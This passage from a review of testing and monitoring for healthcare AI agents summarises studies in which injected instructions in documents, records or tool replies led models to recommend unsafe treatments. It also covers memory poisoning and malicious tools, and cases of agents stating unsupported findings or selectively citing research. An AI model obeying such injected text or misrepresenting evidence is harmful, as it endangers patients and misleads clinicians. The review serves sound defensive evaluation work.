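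These rates show how much damage a bad handoff can do, but they don't measure how often bad handoffs occur. The researchers chose types of handoff that might weaken the stop, and they told the acting agent that a caveat alone was no reason to wait.

Tests that score only an agent's final action can miss defects in the handoff it received. In one comparison, a prompt to check for authorization cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs were still defective. The next agent to receive the same handoff without that prompt could still take a forbidden action.

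This study begins to address the loss of safety instructions in long tasks, a gap that the review of 40 safety benchmarks identified. Its test, which comes from another field, checks whether instructions to stop are lost in a summary. There still appears to be no test for software that silently cuts the oldest text when an agent's context is full.

Summaries also lose facts whose importance nobody has recognised yet. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied chains of agents that left short notes for their successors. The notes left out observations that no single agent could interpret, so later agents couldn't combine them. Suppose a patient mentions tiredness to one agent, constipation to a second and feeling cold to a third. Each complaint is minor, but together they suggest that her levothyroxine dose is too low. In the study's settings where handoffs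 lost the most, the two strongest models regained 70% and 82% of the loss when the writer of each note could see the full record.

Clinicians face the same problem at every change of shift, and many hospitals use a fixed format for it, such as I-PASS. It covers the severity of the illness, a patient summary, a list of actions, and plans for what might go wrong. The person taking over then repeats the main points back. In 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues reported on 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals that had introduced I-PASS along with training. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30%. The study compared the periods before and after the change, so other changes may have contributed.

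Structured handoffs seem to help agents too. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave six models 1,039 tasks that other agents had started. A structured handoff helped every model recover the relevant evidence from software repositories and helped most of them continue other kinds of work. What the handoff contains also matters. When Sun and colleagues added an explicit stop label to defective handoffs, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 81.2% to zero, but adding only the missing condition left it at 73.4%. Their agents did not repeat the plan back to the sender, a step that clinicians take in I-PASS and that would be easy to test with agents.

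Hospitals can borrow the I-PASS handoff format more easily than they can find a way to score it. In 2010, Emily Patterson and Robert Wears concluded that standardised, reliable measures of handoffs between clinicians were still hard to find. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) scores healthcare agents on 342 tasks for qualities including continuity in a clinical workflow. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol that includes handoffs to humans, but provides no dataset.

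### Teams of medical agents

Some medical systems have several agents discuss a case, in the hope that they will correct each other. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined these discussions with MedAgentAudit, an automated tool that checks for ten kinds of failure. The audit covered 14,400 cases in which six such systems answered medical questions about text or images.

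In 16.63% of cases, an agent stated a fact or image finding that the case didn't support, and these claims often survived into later rounds. In 28.76%, the final answer relied on an agent's assigned role instead of the evidence. A wrong consensus overrode a correct minority in 5.11%. Agents repeated their initial views in 98.42% of cases, which isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent that was right at the start has good reason to repeat itself. Discussion didn't reliably improve accuracy, and many teams did worse than a single model when that model was strong.

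The true failure rates are probably lower than these. Medical experts reviewed 400 of the auditor's decisions, including 200 flags. They rejected 48 of the flags and found only six failures the auditor had missed.

A person who joins the agents' discussion can also influence it. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026) found that human interventions at weak points could meaningfully change the course of a diagnosis. This helps if the clinician is right, but if she is wrong, the agents can repeat her mistake to her as their own conclusion.

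### Finding the agent that erred

After an injury, a clinic has to find out which part of the system failed before it can fix the problem. General benchmarks such as the one in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) score whether a method identifies the agent and step at fault. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) added a clinical test by simulating a rehabilitation clinic for children with cerebral palsy who practise walking with a robot. Faults could come from seven sources, including three agents, the robot and a parent. In one scenario, the physiotherapist agent cited research selectively to justify too many sessions.

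The best method had each agent review its own part in the events and then vote privately on the cause. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, it beat a single language model that read the whole log. When agents saw each other's assessments before they voted, they tended to agree on the same culprit, often the wrong one. The scoring also gave the voting method the number of components at fault, which a clinic wouldn't know.

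A failure may have no single cause. In the example of the old thyroid result, the laboratory system sent the wrong test, the refill agent ignored the result's date and the scheduling agent relied on the note. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that failures often have several plausible causes. It argues that benchmarks that accept only one answer have made language models look worse at identifying causes than they are.

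CHAI's six gaps on exchanges between agents now have the following grades.

| Gap | What it would measure | Grade today |
|---|---|---|
| Error propagation in a tool chain | How often one tool's error spreads to later steps | Research benchmark in healthcare, for faults that reach a single agent |
| Handoff failure between screens | How often work goes wrong when it moves between applications | Research benchmark in healthcare, at an early stage |
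| Cross-agent code contamination | Whether one agent's faulty code ends up in another's work | Apparently no test |
| Concurrent EHR read consistency | Whether agents that read a record at the same time get the same facts | Research benchmark in healthcare, for a related problem with writing |
| Context fidelity across handoffs | How much of the necessary information survives | Test from another field only |
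| Failure attribution | Whether testers can tell which agent erred | Research benchmark in healthcare, in one simulated clinic |

### Prompt injection

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes direct prompt injection, which comes through the user's own message, from indirect injection, which comes through other material the model reads, such as a document or a tool's reply. Indirect injection matters more for agents because they read a great deal that their users never see. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could have exposed sensitive data through an email without any action by the user. Microsoft has since patched it.

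Early medical research on prompt injection includes work on models that read images, such as *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. Most later tests measure what a model recommends. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran 216 simulated conversations with three small commercial models and injected hostile instructions into half of them. The models recommended an unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 conversations with an injection (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without one. In a follow-up, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 runs. The follow-up used only one scenario, and newer models have since replaced all three.

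Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, measured how harmful the models' answers were. Their benchmark has 9,697 items, 1,226 of which contain an injection, and they tested 13 models, some trained for medicine. When the injection was in a retrieved document, 53% to 92% of answers were at least moderately harmful, but 2% to 64% were severely harmful. An attack's success rate can therefore greatly overstate the serious harm. The exact figures are also doubtful, because software couldn't read 27% of the LLM judge's ratings and the main results counted those answers as unsafe.

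A team of agents does not always resist hostile text better than a single model. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, added one hostile passage to each of 591 medical exam questions and counted how many right answers changed to a chosen wrong one. The share was 28.7% for a single Qwen model, and 26.8% and 21.7% for two teams of agents that used it. With Llama, the team did worse than the single model, at 60.9% against 52.2%. Every agent on a team reads the same record, including the hostile passage, so they are likely to make the same mistake.

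The best existing defence let through 10% to 24% of these attacks on teams. It did worse when the hostile text contained no instruction and read like a clinician's opinion. Sakib and colleagues cut the rate to between 4% and 7% with software that checks each opinion in the record against the patient's symptoms and test results. When the same models made this check separately, they rejected 84% to 89% of the passages that had misled them. These results are encouraging, but they come from exam questions, which put all the relevant findings in one place. A real chart may not.

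The studies above all score text, whereas the general benchmarks AgentDojo and InjecAgent score what an agent does with its tools. Other industries have started to build their own tests. For example, *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests whether agents that run computer networks avoid acting on permission that appears only in untrusted text.

The closest healthcare equivalent is in *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), which describes 500 attacks on an AI workflow for X-rays. An attack counted as a success if, for instance, it changed a Covid-19 finding, made the model include data it should have left out or triggered a tool call. Some of the hostile text was in information attached to stored X-ray records, so this test covers a clinical data source. No test appears to cover an agent that reads laboratory feeds, referral letters and pharmacy messages and can also place orders, as the refill agent does.

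Injected instructions can also spread through messages between agents. *Social Chain of Thought* (2026) includes a related test in which one member of a diagnostic team always proposes a wrong diagnosis and votes for itself. The general benchmark OS-Harm covers injection for agents that operate a computer screen, and AIShellJack covers it for tools that write code.

| Gap | What it would measure | Grade today |
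|---|---|---|
| Injection through tools | How often text in a tool's reply takes over the agent | Research benchmark in healthcare, for one X-ray workflow |
| Screen content | How often text on a screen takes over the agent | Test from another field only |
| Code injection | Whether outside data can put hostile commands into code that the agent runs | Test from another field only |
| Structured data feeds | Whether the agent withstands hostile entries in clinical data | Research benchmark in healthcare, for X-ray records |
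| Messages between agents | Whether information from one agent can take over another | Research benchmark in healthcare, for diagnostic discussions |
| Clinical workflows | Whether a hostile entry in a form can start or change a workflow | Test from another field only |

### Tools from other companies

An agent's tools may come from many suppliers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for one common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Over that period, tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of tool use. Two-thirds of the tools were for software development, so the figures are weak evidence of how many hospitals use them.

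*SOK* (2026) divides the supply of a tool into three phases: the agent finds the tool, software fetches its code, and the tool runs with certain permissions. Each phase can go wrong. For example, a refill agent might pick the wrong drug-interaction checker from a list, receive a faulty update to the right one, or run it with access to the whole chart when the checker needs only the medication list. A hospital that checks the vendor only when it signs the contract would miss the faulty update.

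General tests cover part of this problem. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) cites MCPTox, a benchmark of malicious tools on real servers. For agents that write code, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues reported in 2025 that at least 5.2% of the software packages recommended by commercial models, and 21.7% of those recommended by open models, did not exist. If someone published a package under one of these names, a hospital's agent could install it and run that person's code.

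In healthcare, MPIB tests whether a model relies on a false document, and MedToolFault tests whether an agent uses a final laboratory result rather than a conflicting preliminary one. Neither test requires the agent to find out who supplied the information.

| Gap | What it would measure | Grade today |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party tool verification | Whether the agent checks where a tool comes from | Test from another field only, for a related problem |
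| Trustworthiness of web sources | How reliable the pages the agent uses are | Research benchmark in healthcare, for documents supplied to the model |
| Software package provenance | Whether the packages in the agent's code are genuine | Test from another field only |
| Provenance of outside data | Whether the agent verifies the source of clinical data | Research benchmark in healthcare, for conflicting laboratory results |
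| Provenance of handed-over context | Whether the agent verifies information from another company's system | Apparently no test |

### People who misuse an agent

Malicious use means a person deliberately uses the agent to do harm. An employee might use it to look through a neighbour's records, or a caller might try to obtain opioids through it. Besides AgentHarm, general benchmarks of misuse include OS-Harm, for agents that control a computer through its screen, and RedCode, which contains requests for malicious programs.

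Two healthcare studies come closer. The silent-access study by Lee and colleagues covers requests designed to make an agent open patients' identifiers, and software that blocks such access. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tests agents that retrieve health records and keep a memory of earlier requests. A user who corrupted that memory could make the agent give a clinician the wrong patient's record.

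| Gap | What it would measure | Grade today |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse capability | How much an agent could help someone who intends harm | Test from another field only |
| Abuse through a computer screen | Whether testing covers the main ways to misuse such an agent | Test from another field only |
| Malicious code | How often the agent writes harmful code on request | Test from another field only |
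| Over-collection of PHI | Whether anyone detects an agent that gathers too much patient data | Research benchmark in healthcare, for identifiers |
| Manipulated context | Whether someone can corrupt information to mislead a later step | Research benchmark in healthcare, for stored memory |
| Task misdirection | Whether the agent resists attempts to divert it from its task | Test from another field only |

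General misuse benchmarks may transfer poorly to hospitals because most of the requests they contain are plainly harmful. In a hospital, whether a request is legitimate can depend on who makes it and why. A pharmacist handling a recall needs a list of every patient who takes oxycodone, and a thief would want the same list. A healthcare test would have to pair identical requests with different users, roles and reasons, and score the agent on both refusing improper requests and completing legitimate ones.

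## Failures that appear only in real use

A test before launch covers one version of an agent on one set of cases. Suppose a clinic's refill agent passes such a test in January and nobody tests it again that year. In March, its developer replaces the underlying language model. In May, the clinic takes over another practice, where many patients speak Vietnamese and have part of their history in a different record system. By summer, the staff barely read the agent's notes on routine renewals. In autumn, the manager lets it answer questions about side effects too, because it has done so well with refills.

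### Drift

The best-documented cases of drift come from prediction models. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) cites Epic's sepsis model, whose alerts rose by 43% across 24 hospitals within three weeks of the first Covid-19 case, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled (1.43 ÷ 0.65 = 2.2). Some of the extra alerts may have been right, since the remaining patients were probably sicker. But the change came from the patients, so a hospital that rechecked the model only after software updates would have missed it.

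An agent can also drift in how it works while its results stay almost the same. Suppose the refill agent checks the date of every thyroid test in January but skips the check in one case in ten after the March update. If one patient in 50 has an outdated test, the skipped checks cause about two wrong renewals per 1,000 requests, too few to noticeably change an accuracy figure. A log of the agent's steps would reveal the change much sooner. Xu and colleagues argue that detecting this kind of drift requires a baseline of the agent's behaviour over repeated runs, which most monitoring systems lack.

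Some agents would be designed to change with use. Thongprayoon and colleagues describe kidney-care agents that learn from clinicians' overrides and patients' outcomes. If hurried clinicians kept dismissing an agent's escalations, it could learn to escalate less.

Monitoring average performance can miss these changes. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched for studies of medical AI after development and found 18. In one, clinically important changes in the data left average performance almost unchanged. Another found that an effective model can appear to get worse. For example, if the refill agent warns that a patient's dose is too high and a clinician lowers it in time, the patient stays well and the warning looks like a false alarm. Retraining the agent on that data would teach it to stop giving such warnings.

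Only a few of the 18 studies in the review covered live use, mostly in radiology, and none monitored a language model in live care. The review included only journal articles published by February 2026, so it would have missed any monitoring that companies do privately.

### What to test after each update

The most detailed published example of repeated testing is a study of Hyperscribe, an agent made by the electronic health record company Canvas Medical. The agent listens to a visit and turns it into chart entries, including prescriptions. For *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write scoring guides for 823 cases, 736 of them from real visits. The researchers then ran each of seven versions of the agent ten times on every case.

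The median score rose from 84% to 95%. Nearly all of the gain came in one step, when the developers switched to newer language models. Their earlier changes to the instructions and data formats had made almost no difference. This update helped, but another could lower scores just as abruptly. Some scores also remained far below the median. Even in the later versions, a quarter of all scores were about 81% or lower, and the standard deviation was about 28 points.

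Each new version cost about $3,600 in computing. Clinicians spent 919 hours writing and checking the scoring guides, which the developers can reuse. A vendor can afford this for each release, but a small clinic probably can't.

Live use also exposed problems that the scoring could not detect. Clinicians left 107 comments over three months, and about a fifth concerned matters such as pausing and stopping a recording. Shah and colleagues report that some problems needed longer investigation, such as contamination of data between patients, whose cause was unclear. The share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December, but these figures aren't error rates, because clinicians chose what to comment on. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical.

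A retest of an agent that places orders would need:

- cases from the clinic's own patients, plus rare ones that testers write, such as a patient who mentions suicidal thoughts during a refill request;
- a score for each step as well as the final order;
- enough runs to separate a real change from chance;
- a list of the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong;
- separate results for different groups of patients;
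- limits, set in advance, that would stop the release.

The number of runs matters because an agent's results vary from one run to the next. CHAI cites a study in which the success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked. Testers would need about 760 independent cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that the share of cases in which an agent checks the test date had dropped from 99% to 97%.

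The list of newly failed cases matters because a higher total score can hide new errors. If an update fixes 40 cases out of 1,000 and breaks 30 others, the score rises by one percentage point. But if the 30 include every case involving a recent pregnancy, the clinic should not install the update.

Some companies have more confidence in testing before launch. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a vendor's account of an agent that talks with patients, concludes that thorough validation before deployment can ensure safety. In the vendor's testing, clinicians tried the agent and flagged safety concerns, which nurses then reviewed. This kind of testing can find faults that exist at launch, but not ones that a later update introduces. By contrast, Qiu and colleagues say of their own system for selective review that certification before launch can't replace monitoring for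 errors afterwards, and that one hospital's thresholds can't be transferred directly to another.

### Evidence on patients' health

Xu, Ko and Kvedar's July 2026 paper is an evidence map, a survey that sorts a field by the strength of its evidence. It grades 29 products and research systems.

| Grade | Evidence required | Number of systems |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No peer-reviewed evaluation | 20 |
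| E1 | Early tests in a laboratory, simulation or clinic, without effects on patients' outcomes | 9 |
| E2 | A prospective, non-randomized study of the effect on clinical work | 0 |
| E3 | A randomized or quasi-experimental study of outcomes that matter to patients | 0 |

Even the nine E1 grades seem too high. Three of them, for products from Oracle Health, Salesforce and Microsoft, rest on vendor claims, press reports or pilots. The list also includes MedGemma, which is a model rather than an agent, and AgentClinic, which is a simulation for testing agents.

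The search ended on 15 October 2025, nine months before the map was published. A second review, *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026), had similar findings. It included 43 studies found by 7 December 2025, most of them simulations or laboratory studies. Few were pilots in clinics, and researchers rarely measured patients' health or safety.

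Several randomized trials have appeared since. The largest, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Half of the clinicians had advice from a language model inside the record system. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other clinicians' patients. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the advice, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Independent reviewers found no sign that the advice was unsafe. Failures were so rare in both groups that even a trial of this size can't rule out a modest benefit or a small harm.

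The randomized trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. The average consultation fell from 4.41 to 3.14 minutes, according to *Accountability for large language models in health care*, and patients found communication easier. Shorter consultations help a busy hospital but don't show that patients got better care. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared usual care with care assisted by Google's AMIE. The evidence map had listed only simulated evidence for AMIE.

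All three trials tested systems that help a clinician, not agents that renew prescriptions or place orders by themselves. Utah's pilots involve such an agent, but their published results mostly measure agreement with physicians.

Trials can also overlook harm if nobody plans to look for it. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviewed 11 studies, of which only two had planned structured monitoring of adverse events, and those two relied mainly on side effects that patients reported. No study recorded how often clinicians followed or overrode the AI's recommendations, so when no harm was found, readers can't tell whether the advice was good or clinicians ignored bad advice.

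### Unequal performance across patients

An agent can get worse for one group of patients while its overall figures barely change. Suppose it gets 1% of 10,000 renewals wrong, and an update raises the error rate to 5% for the 500 patients who speak Vietnamese. The overall rate rises only to 1.2%.

Phone agents carry an extra risk because they must first turn speech into text. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from five large companies and found that they got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Newer systems make fewer errors, but a clinic would have to test its agent with its own callers to learn whether the gap has closed. CHAI's metric for whether a phone agent correctly captures a caller's name and date of birth does not require separate scores by accent or language. An agent that often mishears a group of callers could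 open the wrong charts, or transfer those callers to a human so often that they consistently wait longer.

Some healthcare work has begun on written messages. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested decision-support software and frontier language models on triaging messages from patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes.

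Patients who have changed clinics often or gone without insurance may have sparse records. If there is no thyroid test on file, the agent has to decide how to treat the gap. Assuming the result is normal exposes these patients to more risk, while escalating every such case makes them wait longer for their tablets. A record can also understate how ill a patient is. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a US algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs. At the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients, because the health system had spent less on them.

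CHAI lists four fairness metrics, and none has a threshold that comes from healthcare agents. One of them, the predictive parity ratio, starts with the share of an agent's positive decisions that were right in each group, then divides the lowest share by the highest. Suppose 98% of the refill agent's approvals are right for English speakers and 94% for Vietnamese speakers:

0.94 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.96.

CHAI notes that the article it cites doesn't support a minimum of 0.9. Such a minimum would be a poor one, since the agent in this example would pass easily even though its approvals are wrong three times as often for Vietnamese speakers (6% against 2%). The ratio also leaves out everyone whose request the agent didn't approve.

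CHAI marks all four metrics for use before deployment. A hospital that followed the list literally would not measure fairness again after taking on a new group of patients.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, an AI system runs on live patient data while clinicians can't see its output, so the output doesn't affect care. *STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

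*The silent trial* describes a model built to predict whether a swollen kidney in an infant was due to a blockage. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.90 in development. It scored only 0.50 in a silent trial, where it ran on new patients in the hospital but its predictions did not affect their care. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of data from silent testing.

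Silent trials work less well for agents because an agent's later steps depend on what its earlier ones changed. In a silent trial, a refill agent could read real requests and draft orders that nobody sends, and researchers could compare its drafts with what clinicians did. But if the agent drafted a question to a patient about palpitations, the patient would never receive it, and if it drafted an order for a blood test, no result would come back. Researchers could invent the replies, but the rest of the run would then be a simulation. A silent trial of an agent is therefore most informative about the steps up to its first action.

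An evaluation that hides software's output from staff can't show how they would respond to it. In an NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software, the hospital hid the output from radiologists. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* points out that this removed any risk of automation bias. It also meant that the evaluation couldn't measure automation bias.

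A silent trial is a good time to check whether the agent performs equally well across patient groups, since it uses the hospital's real mix of patients. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* treats this check as a core requirement of this stage. Hospitals should also limit what the agent can read during the trial, because it opens real charts even if nobody sees its output. El Arab and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare and wide differences in how researchers describe and report them.

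### Staged rollout

After a silent trial, a hospital can introduce the agent gradually. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) proposes a pilot in one narrow area, such as paperwork for emergency triage, where clinicians still make the decisions. The hospital then extends the agent to other areas and finally to the whole organisation, with continuous monitoring.

The pilot is the first stage at which staff can misread the agent's output, work around it or come to rely on it. It can also show whether patients hang up and whether escalations overwhelm the inbox. But a small pilot will probably miss rare events. The staff of the first unit have often volunteered, so the next unit may do worse. If the developer replaces the model between stages, the earlier results apply to a different agent.

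Hospitals could learn more from the same rollout by randomizing the order in which clinics get the agent. They could then compare patients at clinics that have the agent with patients at clinics still waiting for it. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, would cost little more than an ordinary rollout and could supply the outcome evidence the field lacks.

Each stage also needs someone with the authority to stop the agent. Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety organisation ECRI, told a conference in November that health systems should decide who that is before they introduce a tool, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

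### Incident reports

Once an agent is in wide use, hospitals depend on people to report what goes wrong. ECRI, a US non-profit, has collected reports of faulty medical devices since 1972. On 25 August 2026, ECRI (2026) extended this reporting network to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses that involve AI. Reporting is free, confidential and voluntary. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. If it identifies a hazard, it sends a hazard report to those concerned, such as manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

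ECRI had begun receiving reports about AI by 18 November, according to Health Data Management, but appears to have published no findings from them. The FDA has also contracted ECRI to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. Schabacker gave no timetable.

In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance, 31% said they had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. The 35% is the most important figure, because most respondents' jobs include knowing about such errors. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These answers don't give an error rate, because ECRI did not count how often anyone used the tools.

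An agent's part in an error can go unrecorded, partly because many harmful events never reach a reporting system. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites an estimate that official reports omit more than 95% of the adverse events documented in medical records. ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care* (2026) ranks the failure to recognise and report harm fifth among the year's ten main concerns for patient safety.

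If someone does file a report, it may not mention the agent. A physician who approves a wrong refill appears in the record as the prescriber, and a nurse who later reports the overdose may not know that software wrote the order. The hospital may have no log of the agent's steps, or may not know which version of the model was running that day.

*From model failure to system harm* proposes that reports record the product and version, the data it received, its output, what the user did next and how severe the result was. It also proposes including a denominator, the number of times people used the product. Suppose one vendor's agent has 12 reported errors in 200,000 refills and another's has 4 in 10,000. The second has a third as many reports but nearly seven times the reported error rate (40 per 100,000 refills against 6). Even then, the difference could arise because the second vendor's clinics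 report errors more diligently.

### Risks with no accepted monitoring method

| Risk after launch | Closest method | Grade today |
|---|---|---|
| An update changes the agent's behaviour | Rerunning a fixed set of cases | Research benchmark in healthcare, for one charting agent |
| Behaviour drifts without an update | Tracking changes in data and performance | Test from another field only, built for prediction models |
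| The agent's tasks widen | Comparing its requests with those it was tested on | Apparently no test |
| Performance differs between patient groups | General fairness metrics | Test from another field only, with early healthcare work on written messages |
| Reviewers check less over time | Planting errors among real drafts | No test |
| Agents' errors harm patients at an unknown rate | Voluntary incident reports | No test that gives a rate |

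The widening of an agent's tasks may be the easiest of these failures to monitor. Each month, a clinic could sort a sample of the requests the agent receives by type and compare them with the types it tested before launch. If 8% of the refill agent's conversations concern side effects, and the pre-launch test included no such cases, the clinic should test the agent on them or stop it from handling them.

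## Why these risks are hard to measure

Many of the missing tests would be fairly easy to build. A tester could put two patients with the same name in a simulated record, or suspend an agent's permissions halfway through a refill. Interpreting the results is harder. A hospital whose agent passed would still need to know whether the pass rules out rare harm and whether the scoring would have caught a mistake.

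### Rare harm

Suppose a clinic gives its refill agent 300 test requests and the agent makes no dangerous errors. If the agent's true rate of dangerous errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent requests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

With 300 requests, the bound is 1%, so the clinic can rule out only higher error rates. An agent that makes a dangerous error in one of every 200 requests would still have a 22% chance of making none in the test.

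If an event never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does the calculation for tests of AI models.

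| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

At a rate of one dangerous error per 10,000 renewals, a service that renews 100,000 prescriptions a year would make ten such errors a year. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's rate is below that would take about 30,000 independent tasks without a dangerous error, and no healthcare agent benchmark has close to that many. Even an agent that passed all 100 PhysicianBench tasks could have a dangerous error rate of nearly 3%.

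The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but test writers usually produce many cases from a few templates. A common correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. The escalation benchmark has 320 test episodes from 32 scenarios, or ten per scenario. If ρ were 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 168 independent episodes, and a run with no failures would rule out only failure rates above 1.8%. Kaur notes that this correction is approximate.

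*Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management* tested GPT-5.3's advice on abnormal cervical screening results. With a prompt based on clinical guidelines, the model made no major unsafe errors. But after the researchers allowed for related questions, the plausible rate of such errors ranged from 0% to 6%.

Some harms require several steps in a row. Suppose a caller must get past four checks before the agent will send an opioid prescription to a pharmacy. A tester starts the agent at each check in turn and fails to get past it in ten tries, making 40 failures in total. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each failure sends the caller back to the start, the tester can be 97.5% confident that the chance of getting past all four checks within 169 attempts is at most 1%. Each try at a single check counts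 as one attempt. If the caller keeps the progress already made, the same 40 failures support that claim for only 10 attempts. An agent that remembers which callers it has verified is closer to the second situation. Both figures assume that real callers are no better at getting past each check than the tester was.

### What severity weights and difficult cases can repair

An ordinary error rate counts a made-up citation and a made-up treatment protocol equally, as Allaf and Ozcan (2026) point out in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. Weighting errors by severity makes better use of the errors a test finds, but it can't reveal errors that never occurred in the test, because they add nothing to the score whatever their weight.

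Researchers also choose how much weight to give each error or scenario. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 real consultations between doctors and specialists. They counted mild, moderate and severe errors as 1, 8 and 24 because these values kept the ranking of models stable. *IatroBench* (2026) instead weights whole scenarios, with 4.0 for emergencies and 3.0 to 3.5 for the rest.

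Suppose one refill agent makes 40 mild errors and another makes 10 mild errors and one severe one. Under the NOHARM weights, the first agent scores 40 points and the second scores 34, so the second looks safer. If a severe error counted as 100 points, the second agent would score 110 and look far more dangerous. A stable ranking doesn't show that the weights match the harm to patients.

Deliberately difficult cases can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose again that one refill request in 500 mentions suicidal thoughts, and that a tester writes 300 requests that all mention them. If the agent escalates every one, its miss rate on such requests is probably below 1%. Its rate of missed suicidal patients across all requests would then be below 1% of 1 in 500, or 1 in 50,000. Supporting the same bound with ordinary requests would take about 150,000 trials without a miss.

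This shortcut works only if the tester knows how common such patients are and writes cases as difficult as the real ones. It also can't cover a danger that nobody thought of. Wu and colleagues explain that experts reviewing a sample of real outputs can judge the harm in those cases but can't systematically find rare, severe failures.

A difficult test must also separate safe agents from unsafe ones. Kaur considers a test that unsafe systems fail 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. One pass cuts the odds that a system is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If unsafe systems erred on 1 in 1,000 ordinary cases and safe ones on 1 in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 ordinary cases without an error to provide as much evidence. But if safe systems failed the difficult test 85% of the time and unsafe ones still failed it 90% of the time, five passes would provide less evidence than one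 pass on the original test.

### Repeatability

If runs are independent, an agent with a 90% chance of completing a task correctly has about a 43% chance of doing so eight times in a row (0.9^8). Researchers use pass^k to mean the share of tasks that an agent completes in all k runs.

Two agents with the same 90% average can behave very differently, and running each task only once doesn't reveal the difference. One might have a 90% chance of completing every task, which gives it a 43% chance of completing the same task in all eight of eight attempts (its pass^8). Another might always complete nine tasks out of ten and always fail the tenth, which gives a pass^8 of 90%. A clinic could manage the second agent more easily because it could find the tasks that the agent fails and give them to staff.

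The main measurements of how much an agent's results vary between runs come from programming. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran agents ten times on each of 500 software tasks, in 12 configurations. Within a configuration, the scores of the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when they set the model to always choose its most likely next word. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

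| Agent | Average on one run | Completed in all five runs | Expected if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
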